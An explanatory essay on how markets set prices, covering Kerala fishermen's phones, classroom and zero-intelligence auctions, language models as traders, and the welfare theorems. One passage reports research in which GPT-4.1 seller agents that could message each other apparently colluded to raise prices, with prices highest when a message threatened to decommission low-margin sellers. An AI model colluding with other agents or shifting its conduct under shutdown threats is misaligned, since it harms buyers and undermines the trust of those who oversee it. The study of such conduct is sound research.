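In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) measured what happens when people suddenly get price information. Fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, could not find out the prices on shore while at sea. Fuel was expensive and the beach markets opened for only a few hours, so a boat could usually visit just one a day, and almost everyone sold at their home beach. On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two beaches within fifteen kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without enough fish, and the price was almost 10 rupees a kilogram. By landing at Badagara, an average boat gave up as much as 3,400 rupees in profit.

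Phone companies brought mobile service to three stretches of this coast at different times, and the signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units at fifteen markets every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. When one region got phones, he compared the change there with that in the other two over the same period. Between 60 and 75 percent of boats eventually got phones, and their crews began calling buyers along the coast before choosing where to land.

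| Service began | Price gap before (rupees per kg) | Price gap after | Boats unable to sell, before | Boats unable to sell, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 7.60 | 1.86 | 8% | 0% |
| July 1998 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 4% | 0% |
| May 2000 | 7.60 | 2.56 | 6% | 0% |

The price gap is the average difference between the highest and lowest prices in a region's five markets on the same morning. Before phones, prices in more than half of all pairs of markets differed by more than the cost of sailing between them. After phones arrived, this was true of 3 to 8 percent of pairs.

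Fishermen's profits rose by 133 rupees a day, or about 9 percent, after the cost of phones and extra fuel. Consumers paid about 4 percent less. Boats without phones gained too, by 97 rupees a day compared with 184 for boats that had them. When the local catch was heavy, crews with phones took their fish elsewhere for a better price, which left more buyers for the boats that stayed, though the crews had no thought of helping them.

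The three separate dates make this strong evidence, because any rival explanation would have to apply in each region just as its phones arrived. Jensen also found no change in how much fish the boats caught or how much the catch varied. He could not directly test whether phones had altered collusion among buyers or fishermen, so he relied largely on interviews for that. Critics have since attacked his method, and some other research has reached contrary conclusions. Each beach in Kerala had a price before phones arrived, but if Jensen is right, a price is of little use to people who can't learn it in time.

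### How eight people arrive at a price

Hayek's tin users and Jensen's fishermen respond to prices that other people have already set. How a price forms depends on the trading rules. Most big stock exchanges, and many exchanges for commodities and electricity, use a *continuous double auction*, in which buyers may post bids and sellers may post offers at any time. Everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest offer. A new bid must be higher than the standing bid, and a new offer must be lower than the standing offer. A trade takes place as soon as somebody accepts either.

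Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good, and four sellers can each supply one. The buyers value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the sellers' costs are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each buyer knows only their own value, and each seller knows only their own cost.

| Unit | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 7 | −3 |

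The largest possible surplus is 15, from three trades. Any price between 5 and 6 is a competitive equilibrium, because at that price exactly three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell.

An auction might open with a bid of 3 and an offer of 9. The buyer with a value of 8 raises the bid to 5, and the seller with a cost of 1 cuts the offer to 6. The buyer with a value of 10 accepts the offer of 6. The seller with a cost of 3 then accepts the standing bid of 5. The buyer with a value of 6 bids 5.50, and the seller with a cost of 5 accepts. The last buyer won't pay more than 4 and the last seller won't take less than 7, so trading stops. The three trades yield the whole surplus of 15, although none of the participants knew the equilibrium price or tried to maximise the total.

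Now suppose the same eight people bargain in private. The buyer with a value of 10 meets the seller with a cost of 7 and pays 8, which leaves both better off. The buyer with a value of 8 buys from the seller with a cost of 3, and the buyer with a value of 6 buys from the seller with a cost of 1. The surplus is 3 + 5 + 5 = 13. The remaining seller has a cost of 5 and the remaining buyer has a value of 4, so they cannot trade. Three units have changed hands, as in the auction, but one cost 7 to make when another seller could have made it for 5. In the auction the first buyer would not have paid 8, because she would have seen the offer of 6.

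Economists judge a market by its *allocative efficiency*, the surplus it achieves as a share of the largest surplus possible. Here that is 13/15, or 87 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because pairing the eight people at random would produce an average surplus of 13.25, or 88 percent, if every pair with something to gain traded.

### Classroom markets

Edward Chamberlin, an economist at Harvard, ran markets like this with his students and described them in *An Experimental Imperfect Market* (1948). He gave each student a card with a value or a cost on it and let them walk around the room and bargain in pairs. In 42 of his 46 markets, the students traded more units than the equilibrium predicted. The four buyers and four sellers show how that can happen. If the buyers with values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 meet the sellers with costs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, in that order, every pair trades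 and gains 3. The total gain is only 12, and it would be higher if the buyer with a value of 4 and the seller with a cost of 7 had stayed out.

Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his experimental work, was one of Chamberlin's students. He thought the theory deserved a fairer trial and made two changes. His participants called out bids and offers for the whole room to hear, and they traded for several rounds with the same values and costs. He ran the first of these experiments in the late 1950s, according to *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020), and published them in 1962.

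One of his markets had eleven buyers and eleven sellers. The buyers' values and sellers' costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, and no trader was told anyone else's. In equilibrium they would make six trades at $2.00. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reprints his results. The average price was $1.80 in the first round, $1.86 in the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 in each of the last three. The typical gap between a trade's price and the equilibrium price fell from 11.8 percent to 3.5 percent.

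Vernon Smith both made bids public and gave his students practice, so a comparison with Chamberlin's experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The equilibrium also stayed fixed while his students traded, but it would shift in the changing economy Hayek had in mind.

### Traders with no intelligence

Smith's students wanted to do well and could learn from one round to the next. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much this mattered by replacing people with "zero-intelligence" computer programs that made random bids and offers. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes two versions, neither of which was designed to seek profit. One chose any price at random, even if it meant a loss. The other also chose at random, but never bid above its value or offered below its cost. With only that limit added, efficiency rose to nearly 100 percent.

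In the example, the limit tends to direct the good to the people who value it most, although none of them is trying to get it. Suppose a seller offers at 5 and each buyer bids at random between 0 and his value. On any one try, the buyer with a value of 10 bids at least 5 half the time, the buyer with a value of 8 does so 38 percent of the time, the buyer with a value of 6 does so 17 percent of the time, and the buyer with a value of 4 never does. Without the limit, all eight traders eventually trade, and the surplus is 12 however they pair up.

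Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction owes its efficiency largely to its structure, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. They wrote that the invisible hand "may be more powerful than some may have thought". Their later paper, *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), showed that efficiency also depends on the people who ought not to trade. In the example, the seller with a cost of 7 wastes 2 whenever he takes the place of the seller with a cost of 5. With a cost of 5.10 he would waste only 0.10, and with a cost of 11 he could never find a buyer.

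The American economist Gary Becker had made a related argument about shoppers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose that many shoppers each have 12 to spend on bread and cheese, both priced at 1, and that they divide the money at random. On average they spend half on each and buy 6 loaves. If the price of bread doubles, they buy 3 loaves on average. They would buy less bread even if they were compensated for the price rise. With 18 each, enough to buy the old average of 6 loaves and 6 cheeses at the new prices, they would still buy only 4.5 loaves on average, because the higher price limits how much bread they can buy. Becker concluded that economists could predict how a market responds to prices without assuming that its members are rational. His argument applies only to the average of a crowd, however, and a shopper who chooses at random may buy a lot of cheese despite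 disliking it.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten of Hewlett-Packard challenged Gode and Sunder in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997), showing that random traders come close to the equilibrium price only when supply and demand are roughly mirror images of each other. Suppose every buyer values the good at 10, every seller has a cost of 2, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should bring the price down to 2, but random traders will deal at any price between 2 and 10. Efficiency can still be perfect, because every trade creates a gain of 8 whatever the price, but the prices mislead anyone who relies on them in the way Hayek described. A potential seller who sees trades at 6 will want to enter a market that already has too many sellers. Cliff and Bruten solved the problem by adding a little learning. Each trader aimed for a profit margin and adjusted it slightly after seeing what others bid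 and paid, and prices then settled near equilibrium.

Gode and Sunder's traders also had many chances to correct a bad bid, because they kept drawing new random prices until they traded or time ran out. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed these extra chances. Without them, refusing to trade at a loss was no longer enough to make the market efficient, and the ability to learn became a clear advantage. The continuous double auction still did better than the other sequential trading rules in the comparison.

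The results for human traders have held up well. In 2020, Po-Hsuan Lin, Alexander Brown and colleagues analysed about 2,000 classroom experiments on trading and bargaining from several countries. Prices and quantities in the double auctions were close to equilibrium and varied little between classes. Participants with more to gain tended to trade earlier, as they would if they were bidding at random within their limits.

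These experiments show that a double auction can capture nearly all the surplus even when traders reason very little, if they stay within their limits and can try again. Extra intelligence may not even help. *Methods Matter* (2020) found that a trading program with no intelligence routinely beat AI-based programs, although the ranking of such programs depends on how researchers simulate the market. Accurate prices are harder to get and seem to require traders who at least notice what others are paying.

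Participants in the experiments also have much less to work out than real traders do. Each student's card states exactly what the good is worth to her. Every unit is identical, so nobody can cheat on quality, and no trade harms an outsider. Outside the laboratory, a baker has to find out what his loaves cost and guess whether anyone will want them tomorrow. The random traders show what trading rules can do once people know these things, but not how people learn them.

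### Language models as traders

Capable AI systems have had mixed results so far, even though random bids can be good enough. Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, repeated Vernon Smith's market experiment with 22 copies of ChatGPT-4, and prices did not converge to the equilibrium.

Struski and colleagues ran the same market with three newer models, ten times each. In each round, the software picked traders at random for up to 300 turns. The table shows how far prices typically were from equilibrium, as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

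| Round | Smith's students | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 28.1 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, improved steadily as the students had, with its efficiency rising from 79 to 91 percent. GPT-5.4 ranged between 36 and 67 percent. If the 22 traders were paired at random and every pair that could gain from trading did so, efficiency would average 67 percent, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance.

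The main cause was haggling. Most of the models' new bids and offers improved on the standing one by a single cent. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between bid and offer had almost closed, and the round often ended before then. With 300 turns and six trades to make, a round allows 50 turns per trade, but closing a $1.00 gap one cent at a time takes 100. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a problem, because prices are less reliable and surplus goes unrealised in the meantime.

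Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders the same and changed the rules. He had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trade in a market much like the eight-person market above, with four buyers, four sellers and three efficient trades. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or offer, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest offers. In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers accept or reject them. In a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices.

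| Trading rule | Efficiency | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rules also affected who gained. Buyers got 84 percent of the surplus when sellers posted the prices, but 14 percent when buyers posted them. The models that posted prices apparently set them so far in the other side's favor that they gave away most of the surplus.

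Some of these differences come from how the experiments were designed. Random pairing would limit efficiency to about 84 percent on average even if every pair with something to gain made a deal, so the models fell 28 points short of what that rule allowed. In Chupilkin's continuous double auction, each trader acted only once per period, which removed the repeated chances that random traders depend on. His figure of 71.5 percent is therefore weak evidence about an exchange where traders can revise their bids all day.

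The effect of a rule also varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 percent in the call market and 35 percent in the continuous auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous auction, with 81 percent against 64 percent in the call market. Gode and Sunder could attribute their results largely to the market's structure because their traders had no strategies, but results with language models also depend on the models' strategies.

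Extra information can make those strategies worse. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade in sealed auctions with three buyers and three sellers. In one version, the traders learned only how buyers ranked by value and sellers by cost. In another, they learned everyone's exact values and costs. Full information reduced the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.5 from 95 to 64 percent, that of Grok 4.7 from 97 to 62 percent, and that of GPT-5.1 from 99 to 91 percent.

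These traders used what they knew to demand more. Suppose a seller has a cost of 1 and her buyer would pay 10. If each knows the other's figure, she may ask for 9 and he may bid 2. The auction allowed no second try, so they would lose a surplus of 9. In every model, full information led sellers to ask for more above their costs. This partly fits Hayek's view that participants need to know very little about each other. But when Erdogan and colleagues had two traders negotiate exchanges of ten different goods, exact information improved the results for nine of the ten models, because good exchanges were harder to find.

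Other experiments suggest that AI sellers may push prices up. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated neighbours who sell electricity to one another. When language models did all the bidding, the sellers took a growing share of the surplus, and prices had not settled by the end of the experiment. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let five sellers running GPT-4.1 send each other messages. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, though the margins of error overlap. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, the average reached $96.26.

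Agrawal and colleagues treated $90 as the competitive price, but it is only the midpoint of a range. All five of their buyers valued the good at $100 and all five sellers at $80, so supply equals demand at every price in between. The messages and the sellers' recorded reasoning are better evidence of collusion than the prices are. Struski and colleagues give another reason for caution, since a high price doesn't prove collusion if language models often miss the equilibrium without colluding.

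Language models do better when they can calculate what a good is worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market for an asset that paid an average of 0.70 per period while cash earned 5 percent, so the asset's value was 0.70/0.05 = 14 throughout. Human traders regularly bid the price far above that before it crashed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept it close to 14, although some other models produced bubbles. No trader in Smith's market could have calculated the $2.00 price this way, because it depended on 21 numbers that other traders held.

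### Trading rules and AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, usually by changing the systems themselves. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) propose that the rules of an exchange should count as part of alignment too. An AI agent that learns from experience will learn whatever tactics the exchange makes profitable. If some of those are harmful, designing the agents well may not be enough to prevent them.

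Continuous auctions reward speed. Suppose a seller has a standing offer at 5.10 when news arrives that makes the good worth 6 to any dealer. The fastest program buys at 5.10 before the seller can cancel, and gains 0.90. Everyone else would have read the same news a moment later, so the fast trade does almost nothing to improve prices, but it gives traders a reason to spend heavily on being first. In 2015 the economist Eric Budish and his coauthors suggested the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and clears them together. Being a thousandth of a second faster then rarely helps, and a trader who wants the good has to offer a better price. The drawback is that prices no longer move continuously.

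Inverso and colleagues want designers to write such rules in a formal language so that they can prove some of a market's properties in advance. A designer could prove, for example, that the exchange never leaves a matching bid and offer unfilled, or that it always respects the order of priority. Other properties depend on what traders do, so a proof about the rules alone will not show whether agents will delay their orders, withdraw when prices become unstable or avoid competing with one another.

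The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiments. Chupilkin's results support its premise, since the same models achieved very different surpluses under different rules. They also show how hard it would be to choose rules that suit every AI agent, because the call market was best for three of his models and the continuous auction was best for the fourth, though some of the gaps were small. Erdogan and colleagues' auctions show the limits of what a designer can prove. With full information, ranking the bids and offers still paired the right buyers with the right sellers almost every time, but Claude Opus 5.5 lost more than a third of the surplus because too many of its buyers bid less than its sellers asked.

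## The welfare theorem: when self-interest leads to an efficient outcome

The eight traders in the double auction exchanged a single good, but an economy has many markets, and each affects the others. When the price of tin rises, canners switch to glass, glassmakers burn more fuel, and heating costs more for people who never buy tin. In 1951 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently proved that self-interested trade can lead to an efficient outcome in all of these markets at once.

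Their result concerns a *competitive equilibrium*, in which everyone takes prices as given and supply equals demand in every market. The *first welfare theorem* is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Pareto had stated this in 1906, with a mathematical argument that Samuelson found hard to follow. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, quotes the economist Franklin Fisher, who counted this theorem and its companion among "the foundations of Western capitalism".

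### A proof in a few lines

The cost of a bundle of goods *x* at prices *p*, written *p*·*x*, is the sum of each good's quantity times its price. If bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, a bundle of 3 loaves and 2 cheeses costs 7.

Person *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ, made up of the value of what she owns, including her labour, and her share of firms' profits. She buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. Firm *j* chooses a production plan *q*ⱼ, in which inputs count as negative quantities, so its profit is *p*·*q*ⱼ. If *e* stands for everything people own at the start, their total wealth is

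*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ = *p*·*e* + *p*·*q*₁ + … + *p*·*q*ₘ.

Now suppose some other possible outcome would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Call person *i*'s bundle in that outcome *y*ᵢ.

Anyone who would be better off could not afford her new bundle, or she would have bought it already. For her, *p*·*y*ᵢ > *w*ᵢ. Anyone who would be equally well off has *p*·*y*ᵢ ≥ *w*ᵢ. If her new bundle cost less than her wealth, she could have bought it, spent the difference on a little more of something, and been better off than she is. Adding up over everyone gives

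*p*·*y*₁ + … + *p*·*y*ₙ > *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ.

But the goods in the new bundles have to come from what people own at the start or from what firms produce. Firms already make the largest profit they can at these prices, so no other production plan is worth more. The new bundles can therefore cost no more than total wealth. This contradicts the inequality, so no such outcome exists.

Suppose a baker owns 8 loaves and a dairy farmer owns 8 cheeses, and each ranks bundles by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of cheeses. At a price of 1 for each good, both have 8 to spend, and both choose 4 loaves and 4 cheeses, which scores 16. The baker would prefer 6 loaves and 3 cheeses, which scores 18 but costs 9. Any bundle he likes better than his own costs more than 8, and any bundle the farmer likes at least as much as hers costs at least 8. Making him better off without hurting her would therefore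 take goods worth more than 16, but all the goods together are worth only 16.

### What the assumptions do

The proof doesn't require anyone to care about other people or know what they want. *Market Failure* reduces the theorem's conditions to three broad ones: there are enough markets, all consumers and producers behave competitively, and an equilibrium exists.

Behaving competitively means taking prices as given. The proof depends on this assumption for the claim that no other production plan is worth more at the going prices. The only baker in town did not take prices as given when he raised his price to 4.50.

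Having enough markets means that every good that matters has a price. In Arrow and Debreu's theory, bread today, bread next March, and bread next March if the harvest fails are three different goods. Suppose a farmer wants to buy insurance against drought and an investor is willing to sell it, but there is no market for it. Trading could make both better off, and the proof cannot rule this out because it adds up the value of goods at their market prices, and the insurance has no price. Buyers also have to know what they are getting, or they may pay for bread and receive sawdust.

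The theorem assumes that nobody is affected by what others consume or produce, except through prices. Vilks (2026), in *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth*, gives the example of a man and a woman each deciding whether to buy a gun. The woman's first choice is that neither has one, but she wants one if the man does. The man wants one whatever she does. Both end up armed, although they would both prefer that neither was. Each has made the best purchase available, but neither has taken account of how that purchase affects the other.

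The proof also assumes that people always want more of something. Suppose a man owns 10 loaves and has no use for more than 4, while his neighbour is hungry and owns nothing. He is content to keep all 10, and she has no money, so supply equals demand. Giving her 6 loaves would help her without making him worse off. The equilibrium is inefficient because he has wealth he has no reason to spend.

Finally, total wealth must be finite. Samuelson showed in 1958 why this matters when new generations keep arriving. Suppose each generation has 3 loaves when young and 1 when old, and bread doesn't keep. If the young always gave the old one loaf, everyone would have 2 loaves at each age, which they might well prefer. The first old generation would gain a loaf, and because there is no last generation, everyone who gives up a loaf would get one back later. A market can't arrange this, because the old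 have nothing to offer that the young will want later. In the proof, both sides of the inequality become infinite, so the contradiction disappears.

### Redistributing first and trading afterwards

By the *second welfare theorem*, any Pareto efficient outcome can be a competitive equilibrium if the government first redistributes what people own. Suppose voters want the dairy farmer to end up with 6 loaves and 6 cheeses, and the baker with 2 of each. The government gives the farmer 4 of the baker's loaves, then lets them trade without fixing prices or telling either of them what to eat. At a price of 1 for each good, she has 12 to spend and he has 4, and they buy the bundles the voters wanted.

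This theorem needs stronger conditions. People must like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and firms must have no economies of scale. Vilks imagines a technology in which *n* workers produce *n*² units. Ten workers make 100 units in one firm, but only 50 if they split into two firms of five. The efficient arrangement is one firm with ten workers, but a price-taking firm would not choose it at any price. If a unit sells for 1 and a worker costs 5, ten workers bring a profit of 50 and twenty bring 300, so the firm always wants to hire more. No competitive equilibrium exists, and neither theorem applies.

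The government also has to redistribute without changing anyone's behaviour. If it takes loaves from bakers because they are rich, fewer people will bake. What economists call a lump-sum transfer avoids this, because nothing the taxpayer does can alter the amount. Blaug's example is a tax on people whose surnames begin with a vowel, which would be useless for helping the poor. The economist William Baumol therefore called the theorem a "fairy tale". According to *The Revolution of Information Economics*, the theorem is generally false when information is imperfect.

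Some textbooks nevertheless use it to argue that governments should redistribute income instead of providing housing, schooling or medical care. That conclusion would follow if lump-sum transfers were possible. Real taxes distort behaviour too, so the choice between cash and free schooling depends on which does less damage for the same benefit.

### An efficient famine

An efficient market serves people in proportion to their purchasing power. This is exactly true in the example where the farmer has 12 to spend and the baker has 4. A planner who measured satisfaction by the logarithm of each person's score, and gave the farmer's satisfaction three times the weight of the baker's, would choose the same bundles as the market. Before the transfer, the planner would have had to weight them equally to match the market. Both outcomes are efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one to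 the other.

Most versions of the theory assume that everybody could survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped this assumption and showed that a competitive equilibrium in which people starve can still be Pareto efficient.

In a numerical version of their model, a village has 100 people and 120 acres. One acre and one unit of labour produce one sack of grain. Each villager can supply 2 units of labour and needs 1 sack to survive. Fifty villagers own 2.4 acres each, and the other fifty own no land.

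Sixty people are enough to farm all the land. The fifty landowners work, so there are jobs for ten of the landless. The wage settles at half a sack per unit of labour, which is just enough to keep a full-time worker alive. At a higher wage, all the landless would survive and compete for the ten jobs, driving the wage down. At a lower wage, none of them would survive, and the landowners would bid it up.

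| Group | People | Sacks each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 50 | 2.2 | 110 |
| Landless with work | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Landless without work | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Forty people starve in a village that grows 120 sacks of grain and needs only 100 to feed everyone. The village has no monopoly, externality or government interference. The outcome is efficient because feeding the forty would mean taking grain from landowners, who prefer more to less.

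Coles and Hammond found that food subsidies would not save anyone in their example, since a person with no income can't buy even cheap grain. Redistributing land would save people. If everyone owned 1.2 acres, labour would be so plentiful that the wage would fall to zero, but each villager would receive 1.2 sacks in rent. They add that the French official Turgot, writing about the famine of 1770 in Limousin, blamed a lack of purchasing power more than a shortage of grain.

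Economists long called such outcomes "Pareto optimal", which makes them sound desirable. Vilks cites a survey that found almost half of the relevant literature still used the phrase in 2011.

### Whether prices reach an equilibrium

In 1954 Arrow and Debreu proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under certain conditions, including no economies of scale. They did not prove that there is only one equilibrium, or that a market would reach it.

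Whether it does depends on *excess demand*, the amount people want to buy at given prices minus the amount on offer. Excess demand usually falls when a price rises, but it doesn't have to. When the price of cheese rises, dairy farmers grow richer and may eat more cheese themselves. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that excess demand in the economy as a whole can take almost any shape, even if every individual is perfectly rational. It must be continuous, depend only on relative prices, and add up to zero in value across all markets, but there are few other restrictions on it.

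A market can therefore have several equilibria. Suppose buyers want more cheese than is for sale when its price is below 2 or between 5 and 8, and less when its price is between 2 and 5 or above 8. Supply equals demand at 2, 5 and 8. All three outcomes are efficient, but farmers will prefer 8. If the price rises whenever there is a shortage and falls whenever there is a glut, a market that starts at 4.90 will end up at 2, and one that starts at 5.10 will end up at 8.

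With three goods, prices may never settle, as Herbert Scarf showed with examples in 1960. In one, a baker owns a loaf and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese, a dairy farmer owns a cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and a winemaker owns a bottle and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. The market is in equilibrium when all three prices are equal. Suppose bread starts at 2 and the others at 1. Then people want more cheese than there is and less wine, so the price of cheese rises and the price of wine falls.

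If each price changes in proportion to its excess demand, the product of the three prices stays at 2, and the sum of their squares stays at 6. At equilibrium the three prices are equal, but equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of about 2.83, so prices circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

Fisher, who spent decades on this problem, concluded that the search for general conditions that ensure stability was "probably a hopeless one". Vilks recounts that Friedman once told Fisher the subject was unimportant because the economy is obviously stable. Kirman, in *Following Walras Down a Road Which Pareto Did Not Share*, suggests that the road from Smith to Arrow and Debreu "petered out" before reaching an adequate explanation of the invisible hand.

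Friedman had a point, because prices in real economies do not usually cycle. Vernon Smith's students reached equilibrium within a few rounds, though they traded only one good with fixed values. Scarf's three people are also unusual because none will accept a little more of one good in place of another. Economists have proved that prices settle when all goods are substitutes in a suitable sense. But a stable price is not necessarily a competitive equilibrium, and the theorem describes only what is true once prices reach that equilibrium.

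### Fixing one distortion among several

Defenders of the theorem usually argue that a market economy comes close enough to meeting its conditions, though they do not think any real economy meets them exactly. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, described competitive equilibrium as a theoretical ideal that "may approximate reality". One might then expect an economy to come closer to efficiency as it meets more of the conditions.

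Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that this is not true in general. In the earlier example, the baker sells one loaf at 4.50 to a buyer who values it at 5, while a customer who values a loaf at 3.20 goes without. Each loaf costs 2, but suppose the oven's smoke also does 1.50 of damage per loaf. Under the monopoly, the total gain is 5 − 2 − 1.50 = 1.50. Competition would lower the price enough for the second customer to buy a loaf, which changes the total gain by 3.20 − 2 − 1.50 = −0.30. Ending the monopoly therefore reduces the total to 1.20, because the high price had limited the smoke, as a tax on it would.

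Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, restated his and Lancaster's tariff example. A small country makes one good and imports two others at fixed world prices. The duty on one import can't change, and the problem is to find the best duty on the other. Suppose the country makes bread and has a fixed duty on coffee, so its people eat too much bread and drink too little coffee.

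| The other import | Best duty on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, a substitute for both bread and coffee | Above zero, but lower than on coffee | A zero duty would draw too many people away from coffee |
| Butter, which people eat with bread | Higher than on coffee | It discourages people from eating too much bread |
| Filters, which people use with coffee | Below zero, meaning a subsidy | It encourages people to drink more coffee |

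If people divide their spending equally among bread, coffee and tea, and the duty on coffee is 50 percent, the best duty on tea is 20 percent. The gain over having no duty on tea is only about 0.4 percent of income.

Small gains of this kind make the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's 1977 argument more plausible. Ng argued that a government which doesn't know the direction of the best correction should keep to the ordinary rule, which here means no duty on tea, because a step in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good. Lipsey objected that this depends on the shape of the welfare curve. With the same equal spending on each good, the harm from raising a duty grows faster at first and then more slowly, so Ng's rule can fail when the existing distortion is large. Lipsey returned to the argument in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), insisting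 that the effect of a policy depends on its context.

Arnold Harberger offered another defence in 1971. He thought that any one policy noticeably affects only a few distorted markets, so economists can keep track of them. Lipsey thought that distortions affect close to 100 percent of economic activity. Neither claim is based on measurement, and the number of distorted markets affected probably varies from one policy to another. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, published in *Cato Journal*, was more dismissive, describing the result as useful in "blackboard demonstrations" but not in analysing public issues.

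Lipsey did not conclude that governments should intervene everywhere, because they know far too little to calculate the best set of taxes for an economy with thousands of distortions. He defended markets informally, arguing that they coordinate activity better than any known alternative, though not optimally. On this view, anyone who proposes a departure from competition has to make a persuasive case for it. Huge permanent tariffs would fail that test, but a carefully designed temporary tariff might pass. This defense of markets is more cautious than the one the theorem seems to support, but it doesn't depend on conditions that no economy meets.

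### Imperfect information and missing markets

When information is imperfect or some markets are missing, markets generally don't do as well as possible, even after counting the resources used to gather information. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed that there is almost always a tax or subsidy that could make everyone better off, even if the government knows no more than anybody else. Many economists had thought that imperfect information left the theorem largely intact. They reasoned that finding things out uses resources, just as making bread does, and that a market might still do as well as possible once those resources were counted.

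One of their examples is a tax on alcohol. Suppose a drink costs 5 to make, sells for 5, and adds 1 to the expected damage from car accidents. Insurers pay for the damage and recover the money through everyone's premiums. They would like to charge heavy drinkers more, but they can't see how much each person drinks. The government doesn't need to know this, since it can tax every drink sold. A tax of 0.10 per drink leads people to give up drinks that were worth at most 0.10 more to them than the price of 5. Each drink they give up saves 1 in damage, for a net gain of at least 0.90. In this simple case, the best tax is 1 per drink.

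The result also changes how economists treat pecuniary externalities, the effects that work through prices. When a second baker pushed the price of bread down, the loss to the first baker and the gain to his customers cancelled out. If the price of beer falls, brewers' losses and drinkers' gains still cancel out, but nothing offsets the additional accidents. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that such effects do not fade in a large economy, because one person's purchases change a price only slightly but affect everybody who trades at that price.

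They concluded that the first theorem identified a "singular set of circumstances" in which markets are efficient. Real firms search for workers, shops run out of stock, and most employees don't receive an exact payment for each thing they produce.

Defenders of markets can answer that governments might not adopt a better tax even if one exists. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledged in a footnote that they had ignored the politics, and that critics might say they had not shown that an improvement was possible. A legislature that can tax beer to make roads safer can also tax imported beer to protect domestic brewers, and manufacturers in Smith's day lobbied for that kind of protection. The right comparison is therefore between imperfect markets and imperfect governments, as Coase insisted.

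The mathematics has a related weakness. Greenwald and Stiglitz ensured that everyone gains by assuming that the government could pay each household its own lump-sum compensation, which Baumol considered impossible in practice. Later theorists avoided this problem by showing that markets with hidden information are generally inefficient even when the government can only pay everyone the same sum and tax trades at a flat rate.

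The political reply is a good reason to doubt that a particular tax will help, but it does not restore the theorem. Anyone who thinks that an unregulated insurance market works better than a regulated one, or worse, has to show it by comparing the two. Greenwald and Stiglitz also admitted that their simple policy advice would not hold in a model with many distortions at once, though they thought that one effect may dominate in some cases. With alcohol, that effect might be fewer accidents.

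### Smith's claim and the theorem

Many textbooks present the first welfare theorem as a mathematical statement of Smith's invisible hand. Blaug called this "a historical travesty". The proof requires perfect competition, in which every firm is too small to influence the price. The French economist Augustin Cournot introduced that concept only in 1838. Roncaglia likewise objects to treating Smith as an early general equilibrium theorist.

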